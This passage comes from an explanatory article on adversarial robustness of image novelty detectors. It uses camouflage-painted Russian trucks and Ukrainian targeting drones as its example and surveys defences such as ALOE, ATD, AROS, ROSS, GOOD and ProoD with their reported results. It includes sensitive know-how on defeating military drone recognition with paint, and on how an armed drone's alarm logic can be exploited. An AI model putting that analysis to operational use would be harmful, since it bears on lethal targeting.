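This prediction is reasonable, but a network doesn't always fail on an unfamiliar truck. The stripes leave the truck's size, its outline against the road and its shadow largely unchanged, and a network that relies on those may still label it correctly. The paint works without any novelty detector if the network misses the truck, but if the network finds it, the paint helps only when a detector raises an alarm and the system holds back. None of the reports says whether the Hornet has a novelty detector.

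The artist Norman Wilkinson devised dazzle camouflage for British ships in 1917. A submarine crew had to judge a ship's speed and heading by eye before firing a torpedo, and the patterns made those estimates harder, though the crew could still see that it was a ship. The stripes on the trucks are supposed to prevent recognition, so the history of dazzle paint doesn't settle whether they work.

Nobody has published measurements of how the paint affects the drones, and the people closest to the fighting disagree with the more hopeful predictions. One of the Russian bloggers who reported the stripes thought they were unlikely to affect modern algorithms. Major Mykola Kolesnyk, who commands a Ukrainian drone regiment, said in UNITED24 Media's *Russia’s “Zebra” Vehicles Are Still Easy Prey for Ukrainian Drones, Commander Says* (2026) that the paint would not prevent strikes at all. He gave no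 figures, and he would have reason to say this whether or not the paint worked.

A useful measurement would compare how often drones find and hit striped and plain trucks on the same roads in the same weeks. Even then, the comparison could be biased if the army painted its most valuable trucks first or sent striped trucks on the most dangerous routes. Testing a network on photographs of the same truck before and after painting would avoid this bias, but it would not show how the paint affects the drone's operator.

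### Human operators and thermal cameras

The main doubts about the stripes concern the human operators. Brave1, a Ukrainian defence innovation programme, told RFE/RL that a human always authorises drone strikes. Humphreys agrees that a person can easily see through the disguise. A striped truck is also far more conspicuous to people than a dark green one. Newdick therefore thinks the paint is useful only where no Ukrainian is likely to see the truck, even through a drone's camera, and that it is presumably meant to avoid detection while software searches for targets.

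The paint is more useful against drones that have lost contact with their operators, because an operator would have recognised the painted trucks. An opponent can cut that contact by jamming the radio link. Lauren Kahn, an analyst at Georgetown University, told France 24 that better jamming had already pushed developers towards drones that can work without a link.

Thermal cameras are a second obstacle for painted stripes, as for printed patterns. Branka Marijan, a researcher at the Centre for International Governance Innovation in Canada, said the stripes would give very little protection against a drone that relied mainly on thermal images. Nick Reynolds, of the British defence institute RUSI, said the protection also depends on how the drone combines its cameras, and on whether the paint reduces the truck's heat signature or comes with thermal camouflage.

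A thermal camera could also expose a simple plywood decoy, which has no warm engine. But a real truck parked all night is cold too, and a decoy's maker can add a heater.

### Repainting and retraining

Humphreys expects any one paint scheme to work only briefly. Developers would retrain the classifier on thousands of images of striped trucks, the Russians would change the pattern, and the cycle would start again. The swirling design may already be a second round of this cycle. Brave1's spokesperson said that Russian forces are continuously testing new camouflage and that Ukraine keeps adapting.

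Painting a truck is cheap and quicker than collecting thousands of photographs of the new pattern, so the painter has an advantage if developers must wait for each pattern to appear. Developers could avoid the wait by putting random patterns on three-dimensional models of trucks and training on the simulated images, which might teach the network to rely more on shape. Newdick notes that developers can train such algorithms quickly in simulation, but that nobody knows how hard it would be to cover an endless supply of patterns.

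Newdick suggests that once developers have adapted to the paint, they could train drones to look for the stripes, because nothing else on the battlefield looks like them. The Russians would then have to repaint every striped truck or accept that the stripes made it easier to find.

Retraining also changes what the novelty detector accepts. If developers add striped trucks to the familiar images, the detector should stop flagging those trucks, but it may also stop flagging other striped things. Marijan warns that a system trained too aggressively on one pattern might identify a logo on a civilian vehicle or a design on a building as a target. Geert De Cubber, a robotics specialist at Belgium's military academy, similarly told RFE/RL that developers who train a network on military buses don't want it to label school buses as military too.

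### The drone's decision

Suppose the patrol drone from earlier sections must follow army trucks. Its classifier labels an ordinary truck, a decoy and a striped truck all as "truck". The drone follows the vehicle unless its novelty detector raises an alarm, in which case it flies home.

| Vehicle | No alarm | Alarm |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary truck | The drone follows the truck, as intended. | A false alarm lets the truck escape. |
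| Decoy | The drone wastes its patrol on a copy. | The drone avoids the copy, but the patrol ends. |
| Striped truck | The drone follows the truck, and the paint has failed. | A correct alarm lets the truck escape. |

An alarm has the same result on the road whether the truck is striped or ordinary, but the usual measures count an alarm for the striped truck as a success and one for the ordinary truck as an error. A detector that flags more striped trucks could therefore get a better AUROC while making the drone worse at its task.

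Suppose following a real truck scores 10 points, following a decoy loses 4, and going home scores zero. The detector flags 5% of ordinary trucks, 90% of striped trucks, and only 5% of decoys, because the decoys are good copies.

| Vehicle | Average value if the drone obeys alarms | Average value if it ignores them |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary truck | 9.5 | 10 |
| Decoy | −3.8 | −4 |
| Striped truck | 1 | 10 |

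Acting on the alarm saves the drone 0.2 points per decoy but loses it 9 points per striped truck. With these three kinds of vehicle, the drone would do better without the detector.

But real roads also have combine harvesters, school buses and other things the classifier may mistake for trucks, and the alarm is there to catch them. Let p be the chance that a flagged vehicle is a real army truck, and h the harm from following it if it isn't. Ignoring the alarm is worthwhile on average only if 10p > h(1 − p), or equivalently p > h/(h + 10).

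If a mistake only wastes battery, h might be 4, and the drone should follow any flagged vehicle with more than a 29% chance of being an army truck. If the drone is armed and the vehicle might be a school bus, h might be 1,000, and the chance would have to exceed 99% before the drone acts. An armed drone should therefore almost always hold back after an alarm, and the opponent can exploit that caution by using a few cans of paint to make a truck trigger the alarm. The paint protects the truck more reliably when a mistake could do more harm.

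Raising the threshold would weaken this protection, but it would also let more civilian vehicles pass as trucks. A better option is for the drone to respond to an alarm by sending the image to an operator instead of flying home. A person can recognise the striped truck within seconds, so the paint gains the opponent only a short delay. This requires a working radio link and an operator with time to look, which is less likely when one person supervises several drones.

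A good decoy raises no alarm, so an operator who receives only flagged images will never review it. The operator would have to check every proposed target, as Brave1 says Ukraine does for strikes, and might still mistake the decoy for a truck. A better novelty score would not solve the problem, because no program can use the image alone to tell a truck from a decoy that produces the same image. The drone would need other evidence, such as a thermal reading, a view from another side or a record of the vehicle moving under its own power.

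## Training and smoothing detectors to resist attack

Two practical ways to make a novelty detector harder to attack are adversarial training, which trains the network on attacked images, and smoothing, which leaves the network unchanged and scores several noisy copies of each input. Both can raise AUROC under attack. Some forms of smoothing can also provide a robustness certificate, but the evidence for the detectors described here comes from test attacks, so its reliability depends on how strong those attacks were.

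### Training on the worst perturbation

Outlier exposure, which Hendrycks and colleagues proposed in 2018, trains a classifier on sample photographs of unfamiliar things as well as familiar ones. The classifier learns to label the familiar images correctly and to spread its softmax shares evenly over the classes for the unfamiliar ones. Adversarial training adds an attack to every training step. For the drone, a step might go like this:

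1. Take a photograph of a truck and find the change within the budget that most reduces the share for "truck".
2. Take a photograph of a harvester and find the change that makes the network most confident in any class.
3. Adjust the network's weights so that it does better on both altered images.

Chen, Li and colleagues (2020), in *Robust Out-of-distribution Detection for Neural Networks*, used this objective for their method, ALOE:

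minimise over θ: average over familiar (x, y) of max [−log F_y(x + δ)] + w · average over unfamiliar x of max [−(1/K) Σ log Fᵢ(x + δ)]

Here θ is the network's weights, Fᵢ is the share of class i, K is the number of classes and w sets how much the unfamiliar images count. Each inner maximum is taken over every change δ with no value above ε. The loss for unfamiliar images is lowest when all the shares are equal. With four classes, that minimum is log 4, or 1.39. The harvester that the drone's classifier labeled a truck with 99.6% confidence would have a loss of 5.0.

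Training uses PGD to approximate the maximum, so the network learns to resist the changes that PGD finds, but a better search may find more damaging ones. Training is also slower. With ten PGD steps, each update takes roughly eleven times as much computation as an ordinary one.

ALOE trains the detector to accept a slightly altered photograph of a truck as familiar. Chen and colleagues tested it on road signs, CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, with sample outliers from a collection of 80 million small web images. They attacked the detector's score in both directions, using ten steps and changing pixel values by at most 1 brightness level. These attacks could raise the miss rate of ordinary outlier exposure by about 95 percentage points on CIFAR-10. ALOE improved AUROC under attack by up to 58 points on CIFAR-10 and 47 on CIFAR-100, with almost no loss of classification accuracy.

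### The 2022 tests

A related method, ATOM, trains on the most informative outliers instead of random ones, but it defends only against evasion. Azizmalayeri, Soltani Moakhar and colleagues (2022), in *Your Out-of-Distribution Detection Method is Not Robust!*, tested both methods with a budget of 8 steps. The table gives AUROC averaged over eight unfamiliar sets, with CIFAR-10 as the familiar set.

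| Detector | No attack | Forced alarm | Evasion | Both at once |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mahalanobis, no defence | 99.5% | 13.6% | 49.5% | 0.0% |
| ATOM | 98.3% | 15.6% | 44.7% | 6.7% |
| ALOE with softmax score | 84.3% | 66.4% | 53.8% | 28.7% |
| ATD | 94.3% | 83.7% | 86.2% | 69.3% |

In the last column, the attacker alters every image, both familiar and unfamiliar. Azizmalayeri and colleagues consider attacks on only one kind more realistic. For a drone they are probably right, because an opponent is unlikely to alter every vehicle on the road.

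Some earlier defences looked strong because their testers attacked the classifier rather than the detector. One, OSAD, had an AUROC of 81.3% when the attack targeted the classifier's label and 54.4% when it targeted the novelty score.

ATD, the study's new defence, uses features from a classifier that has already had adversarial training. A generator produces feature vectors for unfamiliar images, and a second network learns to tell these from the feature vectors of real familiar images. The training also includes attacked photographs of food as real outliers. AutoAttack, a broader attack that runs several methods and keeps the most damaging result, reduced ATD's AUROC by less than one point further.

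The invented features help because the choice of training outliers matters more under attack. Suppose familiar images score from 0 to 9, real unfamiliar images score 11 or more, and an attacker can move any score by 1. A threshold of 10 stops every attack. But if the training outliers all score 15 or more, any threshold from 10 to 14 looks perfect in training. At 14, an unfamiliar image that scores 12 passes as familiar even without an attack, and one that scores 14.5 passes with one. Training outliers close to the familiar images would rule out thresholds that are too high.

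### AROS

*Adversarially Robust Out-of-Distribution Detection Using Lyapunov-Stabilized Embeddings* (Mirzaei and Mathis, 2024) presents AROS, a defence that needs no outlier images. AROS first adversarially trains a classifier on in-distribution images, then fits a Gaussian to each class's feature vectors. It samples improbable vectors from these Gaussians to use as outliers.

AROS then passes each feature vector z through a differential equation, dz/dt = h(z), where h is a small trained network. Training encourages familiar and unfamiliar vectors to settle at separate rest points, so that a small displacement shrinks over time. In the simplest case, dz/dt = −(z − z*), a displacement from the rest point z* shrinks to e⁻ᵗ of its original size. AROS runs the equation for 5 units of time, which would leave less than 1% of the displacement. This works only for vectors that start close enough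 to the right rest point. If an attacker pushes a harvester's features far enough, the equation carries them to the rest point for familiar vectors.

Mirzaei and Mathis attacked both familiar and unfamiliar images with 1,000 steps of PGD and a budget of 8. With CIFAR-10 as the familiar set and CIFAR-100 as the unfamiliar one, they obtained these results:

| Detector | AUROC, no attack | AUROC, attacked | Miss rate at 95%, no attack | Miss rate at 95%, attacked |
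|---|---|---|---|---|
| ATOM | 94.2% | 1.6% | 24.0% | 96.4% |
| ALOE | 78.8% | 16.1% | 38.6% | 89.2% |
| ATD | 82.0% | 37.1% | 47.3% | 86.2% |
| AROS | 88.2% | 80.1% | 39.3% | 45.2% |

ATD did much worse here than in 2022. Mirzaei and Mathis attribute this to the earlier average, which included easy sets such as handwritten digits. On ImageNet, with photographs of textures as the unfamiliar set, an attack with a budget of 4 lowered AROS's AUROC from 78.3% to 69.2% and ATD's from 74.2% to 15.7%.

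Most of AROS's advantage comes from the stability terms in its training objective. When Mirzaei and Mathis replaced this objective with an ordinary one, AUROC under attack on the CIFAR test fell from 80.1% to 17.6%. A stage that shrinks displacements can also shrink the gradients that PGD follows, so PGD might understate AROS's vulnerability. The AutoAttack results are evidence against this. AROS scored 78.9% under the standard version, which includes a gradient-free method, and 76.4% under a version that adapts its search to the target. Both are general-purpose attacks, though, and an attack designed to push features from one rest point to the other might do better.

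### Sharpness-aware training

Adversarial training can settle on weights where the loss rises steeply if the weights change slightly. Li, Chang and Chen (2025), in *Sharpness-Aware Geometric Defense for Robust Out-Of-Distribution Detection*, tried to avoid this by also considering the worst small change u to the weights:

minimise over θ: max L(θ + u), with u no larger than a set amount

SaGD maps images onto two curved feature spaces and scores them by nearest-neighbour distance, using no outlier photographs. With CIFAR-10 as the familiar set, six unfamiliar sets and an attack budget of 8, its AUROC was 95.8% without an attack and 94.7% under ten steps of PGD. Averaged over the clean test and five attacks, its AUROC was 94.8% and its miss rate was 27.7%, compared with 87.4% and 42.6% for ATD. On CIFAR-100, its average AUROC was 87.6%, compared with 77.4% for ATD.

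These results look better than AROS's, but the attacks were probably weaker. Li and colleagues used a standard toolbox of attacks on classifiers and don't say whether they adapted the attacks to target the novelty score. On CIFAR-10, a one-step attack did more damage than ten-step PGD, although a well-tuned attack should improve with more steps. On CIFAR-100, PGD slightly raised SaGD's AUROC, from 87.3% to 88.1%, which an attack on the score should not do. One detector without adversarial training kept an AUROC of 87.8% under the same PGD attack on CIFAR-10. Longer attacks and AutoAttack also did little damage to SaGD, but they have the same problem if they targeted the classifier. The OSAD result shows that attacking the classifier and attacking the score can have very different effects.

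### The median of noisy copies

Median smoothing works with an already trained network. The detector makes several copies of the image, adds different random noise to each, scores them and uses the median score. Suppose an attacker has lowered a harvester's novelty score from 91 to 43, below the alarm threshold of 50. Five noisy copies might score 47, 58, 66, 72 and 80, and the median of 66 would trigger the alarm.

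The protection comes mainly from the noise, which disrupts changes that the attacker fitted to the exact pixels. The median also ignores a few extreme scores, but this helps less because the attacker's change is present in every noisy copy. If a change still lowers the score on most copies, it lowers the median too.

Stoica, Hekal and Lomuscio (2026), in *A Robust Out-of-Distribution Detection Framework via Synergistic Smoothing*, extended this idea in a detector called ROSS, published in May 2026. ROSS also measures how much the scores vary between copies, on the theory that the scores of unfamiliar images are less stable. It uses scores where higher means *more* familiar and goes through these steps:

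1. Make 25 copies and add random noise with a standard deviation of 0.1. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, this is about 25 brightness steps.
2. Score the copies with an existing detector and take the median, m.
3. Compute d, the median distance of the scores from m.
4. Compare m with c, the level that 95% of familiar validation images exceed, and compute the final score:

R = min(c, m) + max(0, m − c) · (1 + 0.05/d)

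Suppose c is 0.6 and two images both have a median of 0.8. If d is 0.01 for one of them, its final score is 0.6 + 0.2 × 6 = 1.8. If d is 0.1 for the other, its final score is 0.6 + 0.2 × 1.5 = 0.9. An image with a median of 0.5 keeps that score, however stable it is.

Under this formula, R is above c exactly when m is above c, so with the alarm threshold set at c, the stability bonus never changes whether the alarm sounds. The bonus only reorders images that have already passed. An attacker therefore needs to raise the median and can ignore the stability measure.

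Without an attack, the bonus raised average AUROC from 83.7% to 84.7% on CIFAR-10 but made almost no difference on the larger problems, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet. On those two, the stability measure alone did worse than guessing. The attack tests did not include the median alone, so they don't show how much the bonus contributes to robustness.

### ROSS under attack in both directions

Stoica and colleagues attacked each detector with 40 steps of PGD. They applied ROSS to four existing scores, and it worked best with fDBD, which estimates how close an image's features are to the boundary between two classes. They compared it with PRO, which shifts each image to make it look less familiar before scoring it. The table gives average AUROC over six unfamiliar datasets, with CIFAR-10 as the familiar one.

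| Budget (brightness steps) | Attack | Softmax | PRO with fDBD | ROSS with fDBD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | forced alarm | 68.4% | 82.7% | 81.0% |
| 2 | evasion | 57.8% | 74.9% | 81.0% |
| 4 | forced alarm | 48.7% | 72.4% | 74.3% |
| 4 | evasion | 25.1% | 47.6% | 74.6% |
| 8 | forced alarm | 27.9% | 54.1% | 59.1% |
| 8 | evasion | 3.8% | 19.6% | 58.8% |

PRO resists forced alarms much better than evasion, whereas ROSS does about equally well against both. Some of the improvement over softmax comes from a different base score, since fDBD alone reached 17.9% under the strongest evasion attack. ROSS raised the softmax score itself from 3.8% to 52.7%.

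On CIFAR-100 with a budget of 8, ROSS with fDBD had an AUROC of 42.6% against forced alarms and 44.7% against evasion. Both are worse than guessing, though well above softmax's 18.5% and 5.7%. Stoica and colleagues also tested ROSS on ImageNet, but only without an attack.

An AUROC of 3.8% means that, given a random attacked harvester and a random ordinary truck, the softmax detector rates the harvester as more familiar about 96 times in 100. Reversing the detector's scores wouldn't help, because it would then be wrong about images that nobody had attacked. With ROSS, the detector ranks the pair correctly about 59 times in 100, compared with 50 for random guessing.

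At a practical threshold, where the operator accepts false alarms on 5% of ordinary vehicles, ROSS with fDBD misses 82% of attacked harvesters. An alarm that sounded at random for 5% of vehicles would miss 95%. ROSS with fDBD misses 40% of unfamiliar images without an attack, 51% with an attack budget of 2, and 61% with a budget of 4.

Checking more frames catches more attacks but also raises more false alarms. If ten frames gave independent results, the chance of at least one alarm would be 86% for an attacked harvester and 40% for an ordinary truck. Real frames are not independent, and an attacker who can edit one can usually edit the next.

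For forced alarms, the reported miss rate of 84% is harder to apply, because it holds only if the operator raises the threshold until 95% of the *attacked* familiar images pass. In service the threshold is already fixed, so the attack would instead cause extra false alarms, which Stoica and colleagues don't report.

### Whether the attack targeted the whole defence

The attacks in the ROSS table used the gradients of the base score, such as softmax or fDBD, without accounting for the noise or the median. Stoica and colleagues argue that this is a strong test because the base score gives the attacker precise gradients, whereas averaging over random noise makes gradients less reliable.

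One adaptive test, described in an appendix, attacked ROSS itself by averaging over the noise. On CIFAR-10, with a budget of 4 and five noisy copies, it did less damage than the ordinary attack, leaving AUROC about 3 points higher and the miss rate about 7 points lower. Attacks without access to the network's internals also failed to lower the score reliably within a budget of 8.

The adaptive result is weak evidence that ROSS is robust. An attacker who knows the whole defence can still choose the ordinary attack, so an adaptive attack that does less damage than the ordinary one is not the best available. Carlini and Wagner's adaptive attack on the dropout detector also did poorly before they found a better objective. A stronger test of ROSS would average the slopes over many noisy copies at each step, take more steps, and start from the result of the ordinary attack. Until someone runs such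 a test, 58.8% is best read as an upper limit on ROSS's AUROC at that budget.

### Clean accuracy and computing time

Both defences make the detector worse on unattacked images. Mirzaei and Mathis compared a standard classifier with an adversarially trained one, using the same softmax score for both, with CIFAR-10 as the familiar set and CIFAR-100 as the unfamiliar one. Adversarial training lowered AUROC from 87.9% to 79.3% without an attack, and raised it from zero to only 16.0% under attack. They reported that AROS scored about 10 points below the best undefended detectors on clean images. Starting from a network adversarially trained on ImageNet recovered some of this loss but often reduced robustness.

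In smoothing, the amount of noise directly determines how much detection performance is lost on clean inputs. Stoica and colleagues measured this for ROSS on CIFAR-10, using GEN, a score related to softmax, as the base score. The attacks in the table use a budget of 8.

| Noise | AUROC, no attack | Miss rate at 95%, no attack | AUROC, forced alarm | AUROC, evasion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.025 | 91.2% | 32.2% | 44.8% | 18.9% |
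| 0.05 | 89.6% | 36.1% | 54.9% | 43.9% |
| 0.1 | 84.7% | 45.8% | 56.9% | 54.3% |
| 0.25 | 58.8% | 82.1% | 55.8% | 50.5% |

Raising the noise from 0.025 to 0.1 almost triples AUROC under evasion, but the detector also misses about 14 more of every 100 unattacked unfamiliar images. At 0.25 the detector is hardly better than guessing, with or without an attack. If opponents rarely attack, the drone may lose more to ordinary misses than it gains from the defence.

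AROS took 30 hours to train for CIFAR-10 on one graphics card and 430 hours for ImageNet. ROSS needs no training but scores 25 copies of every image. On a desktop graphics card that processed the copies together, this raised the time per CIFAR-10 image only from 9.6 to 11.4 milliseconds. The increase could be larger for images 224 pixels wide, which have 49 times as many pixels as CIFAR-10's 32-pixel-wide images, and on a drone, whose processor may have no spare capacity to run the copies in parallel. Using five copies instead of 25 gave almost the same AUROC, so an operator could avoid much of the extra computation.

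### Digital budgets and physical attacks

All of these tests allowed small changes to every pixel, whereas printed patterns and paint make large changes to fewer pixels. Training a detector against changes of 8 steps is therefore weak evidence that it would resist printed patterns or paint.

Smoothing has a similar limit. Noise of about 25 steps can disturb a faint digital change, but it leaves a bold printed pattern clearly visible. Attackers who design patterns for many views already simulate blur and changes in brightness, and they could simulate random noise too.

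Engineers could train against simulated patches or paint schemes instead of small pixel changes, so that the inner search looks for the worst pattern that fits on the vehicle. This might help against similar patterns, but the engineers would have to guess what the opponent will print. NAPGuard's difficulty with naturalistic patches shows how much that guess matters. Neither training nor smoothing would stop a good decoy.

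## Certified bounds on what a perturbed unfamiliar input can score

A better attack might lower the results in the last section. A certificate avoids this problem because it is a mathematical proof that no change within a stated budget can move an output past a stated bound, even if the attack has not been invented yet. For a novelty detector based on softmax shares, the output to bound is the classifier's confidence, which is its largest share. If a proof shows that the confidence stays low for every image within a few brightness steps of a photograph of a harvester, no attack of that size can make the photograph pass as a familiar vehicle.

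### Passing intervals through a network

The certificates for GOOD and ProoD, described below, use interval bound propagation (IBP). IBP computes lower and upper bounds on each neuron's value instead of a single value.

Suppose a neuron receives the pixel values 0.5 and 0.2, on a scale from 0 to 1, and an attacker may change each by up to 0.1. The inputs then lie between 0.4 and 0.6 and between 0.1 and 0.3. The neuron multiplies the first input by 2 and the second by −1, then adds 0.1. Because the second weight is negative, the output is lowest when the second input is highest:

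lowest output = 2 × 0.4 − 1 × 0.3 + 0.1 = 0.6

highest output = 2 × 0.6 − 1 × 0.1 + 0.1 = 1.2

Without an attack the output is 0.9. Many networks then apply a function called ReLU, which replaces negative values with zero and here changes nothing. For a whole layer with weights W and constants b, the rule is

upper = ReLU(W₊ · upper inputs + W₋ · lower inputs + b)

lower = ReLU(W₊ · lower inputs + W₋ · upper inputs + b)

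W₊ contains only the positive weights and W₋ only the negative ones. The results become the input intervals for the next layer.

These intervals always contain the true range, but they can be too wide. Suppose a second neuron adds the same two inputs, so its output lies between 0.5 and 0.9. If the next layer subtracts the second neuron's output from the first's, IBP gives a range from 0.6 − 0.9 = −0.3 to 1.2 − 0.5 = 0.7. The true range is only −0.1 to 0.5. To reach −0.3, the first pixel would have to be 0.4 for one neuron and 0.6 for the other, which IBP allows because it doesn't track that both neurons receive the same pixel. The computed range is 1.67 times as wide as the true one, and ten layers that each widened it by the same factor would make it about 165 times as wide.

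Interval bounds can be weak on an ordinary network. Gowal, Dvijotham and colleagues (2018) showed in *On the Effectiveness of Interval Bound Propagation for Training Verifiably Robust Models* that a suitable training objective and schedule can largely solve this problem by producing weights for which the bounds are tight.

### GOOD

Bitterwolf, Meinke and Hein (2020), in *Certifiably Adversarially Robust Detection of Out-of-Distribution Data*, applied this kind of training to novelty detection in a method called GOOD. For a given image, IBP produces an upper limit uₖₗ on how far the raw score of class k can exceed that of class l anywhere within the budget. The confidence then can't exceed

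max over k of 1 / (exp(−uₖ₁) + exp(−uₖ₂) + …)

where uₖₖ is zero. With the drone's four classes, if every limit between two different classes is 0.5, the confidence can't exceed about 35%. If every limit is 5, the bound is 98%, which is too high to be useful.

GOOD trains on familiar images in the usual way. On sample unfamiliar images, it minimises log(u²/2 + 1), where u is the largest of the limits. The logarithm is needed because u can be several orders of magnitude larger than the ordinary loss. On harder datasets, introducing this term all at once still makes the network assign equal probability to every class for every image, so Bitterwolf and colleagues gradually increased the term's weight and the perturbation budget.

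The unfamiliar training images came from a collection of small web pictures, some of which still showed objects from the familiar classes. Forcing low confidence on these pictures also lowered confidence on familiar images. One version, GOOD₈₀, therefore applies the bound only to the 80% of unfamiliar images in each batch that are easiest to certify. For the other 20%, it lowers confidence only on the unaltered image.

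For one photograph of a chimpanzee, GOOD₈₀ trained on CIFAR-10 was certified to have at most 22.7% confidence in any class, compared with 10% if it spread its confidence equally over the ten classes. This bound holds for every change of up to 0.01 per pixel value, or about 2.5 brightness steps. A network trained with ordinary outlier exposure also had low confidence on the original photograph, but an attack within the same limit made it overconfident.

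Bitterwolf and colleagues combine many such proofs into one figure by replacing the confidence of each unfamiliar image with its certified upper bound and then computing AUROC as usual. The result is the guaranteed AUROC, a lower limit on the AUROC when an attacker alters every unfamiliar image in the worst permitted way. Testing with an attack gives an upper limit on the same value, because the attack may not find the worst change.

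| Familiar images | Unfamiliar images | Budget (brightness steps) | AUROC, no attack | AUROC, attacked | Guaranteed AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | clothing | 77 | 100.0% | 96.5% | 78.0% |
| Handwritten digits | handwritten letters | 77 | 99.0% | 53.8% | 3.3% |
| House numbers | CIFAR-10 | 8 | 99.7% | 98.4% | 98.1% |
| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | 2.5 | 85.6% | 48.2% | 42.3% |

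The last row uses GOOD₈₀, and the other rows apply the bound to every unfamiliar training image. The guarantee is nearly perfect for house numbers. For letters, the true worst case could be from 3.3% to 53.8%. The last row's 42.3% is worse than guessing, but an attack reduced ordinary outlier exposure from 92.4% to 11.0% on the same test.

GOOD₈₀ labelled 90.1% of CIFAR-10 images correctly, the same as a normally trained network of that design. Certifying the *labels* of familiar images lowers accuracy much more. Bitterwolf and colleagues cite 71.2% for an IBP-trained classifier with a budget of 2 steps. GOOD probably avoids this loss because its training requires low confidence only around unfamiliar images, where the network has no classes to tell apart.

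### ProoD

IBP works best on shallow networks, so GOOD can't use the deeper classifiers that reach about 95% on CIFAR-10. Meinke, Bitterwolf and Hein (2021), in *Provably Adversarially Robust Detection of Out-of-Distribution Data (Almost) for Free*, avoided this limit by using two networks. In their method, ProoD, a small certified discriminator estimates p(i|x), the probability that image x is in-distribution. An ordinary classifier of any design estimates p(y|x, i), the probability of class y if the image is familiar. With K classes, the combined output is

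p(y|x) = p(y|x, i) · p(i|x) + (1/K) · (1 − p(i|x))

When the discriminator rates an image as unfamiliar, the output moves towards equal shares, whatever the classifier's answer. The classifier's share can't exceed 1, so for every altered image x′ within the budget,

p(y|x′) ≤ 1/K + ((K − 1)/K) · max p(i|x′)

Only the last term needs a certificate, and IBP provides it. Suppose IBP proves that no permitted change to a harvester photograph can raise the discriminator's estimate above 10%. Even if an attacker makes the classifier 100% certain of "truck", the drone's final confidence can't exceed 25% + 75% × 10% = 32.5%.

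The discriminator trains on equal numbers of familiar and unfamiliar images and on the worst case for the unfamiliar ones, so it rates too many images as unfamiliar. Meinke and colleagues correct this by adding a constant Δ to its raw score, which multiplies the odds that an image is familiar by exp(Δ). Setting Δ to 3 raises the harvester's certified limit from 10% to 69% and the limit on its final confidence from 32.5% to 77%. A higher Δ improves results on ordinary images but weakens the guarantee. On CIFAR-10 against CIFAR-100, the discriminator alone had an AUROC of 62.9% without an attack and a guaranteed AUROC of 57.1% under attack. For the full system with Δ at 3, these figures were 89.8% and 46.1%.

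The table gives ProoD's AUROC with a budget of 0.01, about 2.5 steps.

| Familiar images | Unfamiliar images | No attack | Attacked | Guaranteed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | 89.8% | 46.8% | 46.1% |
| CIFAR-10 | house numbers | 98.3% | 54.1% | 53.3% |
| CIFAR-100 | CIFAR-10 | 76.6% | 17.4% | 17.3% |
| Nine types of animal from ImageNet | flowers | 96.9% | 58.0% | 57.5% |
| Nine types of animal from ImageNet | aircraft | 99.8% | 67.9% | 67.4% |

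Classification accuracy was about the same as with outlier exposure, at 95.0% on CIFAR-10. The attacked and guaranteed values never differed by more than 1.4 points, so on these tests no attack within the budget can do much more damage, and a sharper proof method couldn't raise the guarantee much. The remaining weakness is in the detector itself. ROSS, the smoothing detector of Stoica and colleagues, has higher AUROC under some test attacks, but nobody has proved how far a better attack could lower it.

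### Guarantees at a working threshold

A guaranteed AUROC above 50% doesn't ensure that the detector will catch any altered unfamiliar images. Suppose 60 of 100 familiar images have a confidence of 99%, the other 40 have 75%, and every unfamiliar image has a certified upper limit of 80%. The guaranteed AUROC is 60%. But to accept 95% of familiar images, the operator must accept any image with a confidence of 75% or more. The certificates then don't rule out an attack that gets every unfamiliar image accepted.

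The guarantees from ProoD and GOOD are of little use to an operator who must keep false alarms at 5%. Meinke and colleagues state that none of the methods they compared gave useful bounds on the miss rate under attack at that setting. *Diffusion Denoised Smoothing for Certified and Adversarial Robust Out-Of-Distribution Detection* (Franco, Korth and colleagues, 2023) later reported results on CIFAR-10, where ProoD's guaranteed upper bound on the miss rate was 100%. GOOD's was 72%, but this average includes sets of random noise, which are easy to certify.

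### DISTRO

DISTRO, a method from Franco and colleagues, keeps ProoD's discriminator and adds a denoiser in front of the classifier. The system adds random noise to the image, then cleans it in one step with a diffusion model, a network trained to remove such noise. This tends to remove the attacker's changes too.

| CIFAR-10 as the familiar set, budget 0.01 | ProoD | DISTRO |
|---|---|---|
| AUROC, no attack | 98.7% | 98.7% |
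| AUROC, attacked | 64.2% | 83.2% |
| Guaranteed AUROC | 59.6% | 59.5% |

The guarantee comes from the discriminator, so it hardly changes. The gain under attack is unproven, and Franco and colleagues note that the denoiser's randomness makes standard attacks much less effective. When they retrained both methods on the same network design, the gain shrank from 19 points to 7. The denoiser made the classifier's labels more robust. With a budget of 2 steps, the classifier labelled 73% of attacked familiar images correctly, compared with 3% for ProoD.

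Franco and colleagues also proposed a certificate that works for any classifier. It uses randomised smoothing, which averages the softmax shares over many noisy copies of an image. Copies of two nearby images overlap heavily, so their averages can't differ much. If the noise has standard deviation σ and the largest average share p is above 50%, no change shorter than σ · Φ⁻¹(p) in Euclidean distance can raise the largest share above

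p + √(2/π) · Φ⁻¹(p)

Here Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the normal cumulative distribution. With σ at 0.12 and p at 60%, the proof shows that changes up to a length of 0.03 cannot raise the confidence above 80%. A change of that length, spread evenly over a CIFAR-10 image, alters each value by only about a seventh of a brightness step. When p exceeds about 66%, the limit is above 100% and does not constrain the confidence.

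DISTRO's guaranteed AUROC under this certificate was 89.0%, but this is much weaker than it looks. Images with p at or below 50% got a score of zero, even though the slope of the average allows an attacker to raise their confidence. For example, a change of length 0.03 could take an unfamiliar image from 45% to as much as 65%. The calculation also used upper bounds for familiar images, which makes them look more familiar than they are, and gave each image its own radius instead of a common budget. Franco and colleagues warn against comparing the figure directly with ProoD's. Certification required 10,000 noisy copies per image, far too many for a drone checking 20 frames a second.

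One entry in their retrained comparison must be wrong. ATOM has a guaranteed AUROC of 97.6% but an AUROC of 62.8% under attack at the same pixel budget, and the guaranteed value can't be higher than the value under attack.

### Work since 2024

Recent research doesn't appear to have produced a stronger pixel-budget guarantee for unfamiliar images than ProoD's, though some studies have certified other things. *HALO* (Keenan, Erfani and Leckie, 2025) raised average AUROC under attack by 7 points over the next best method, but it uses adversarial training and provides no certificate.

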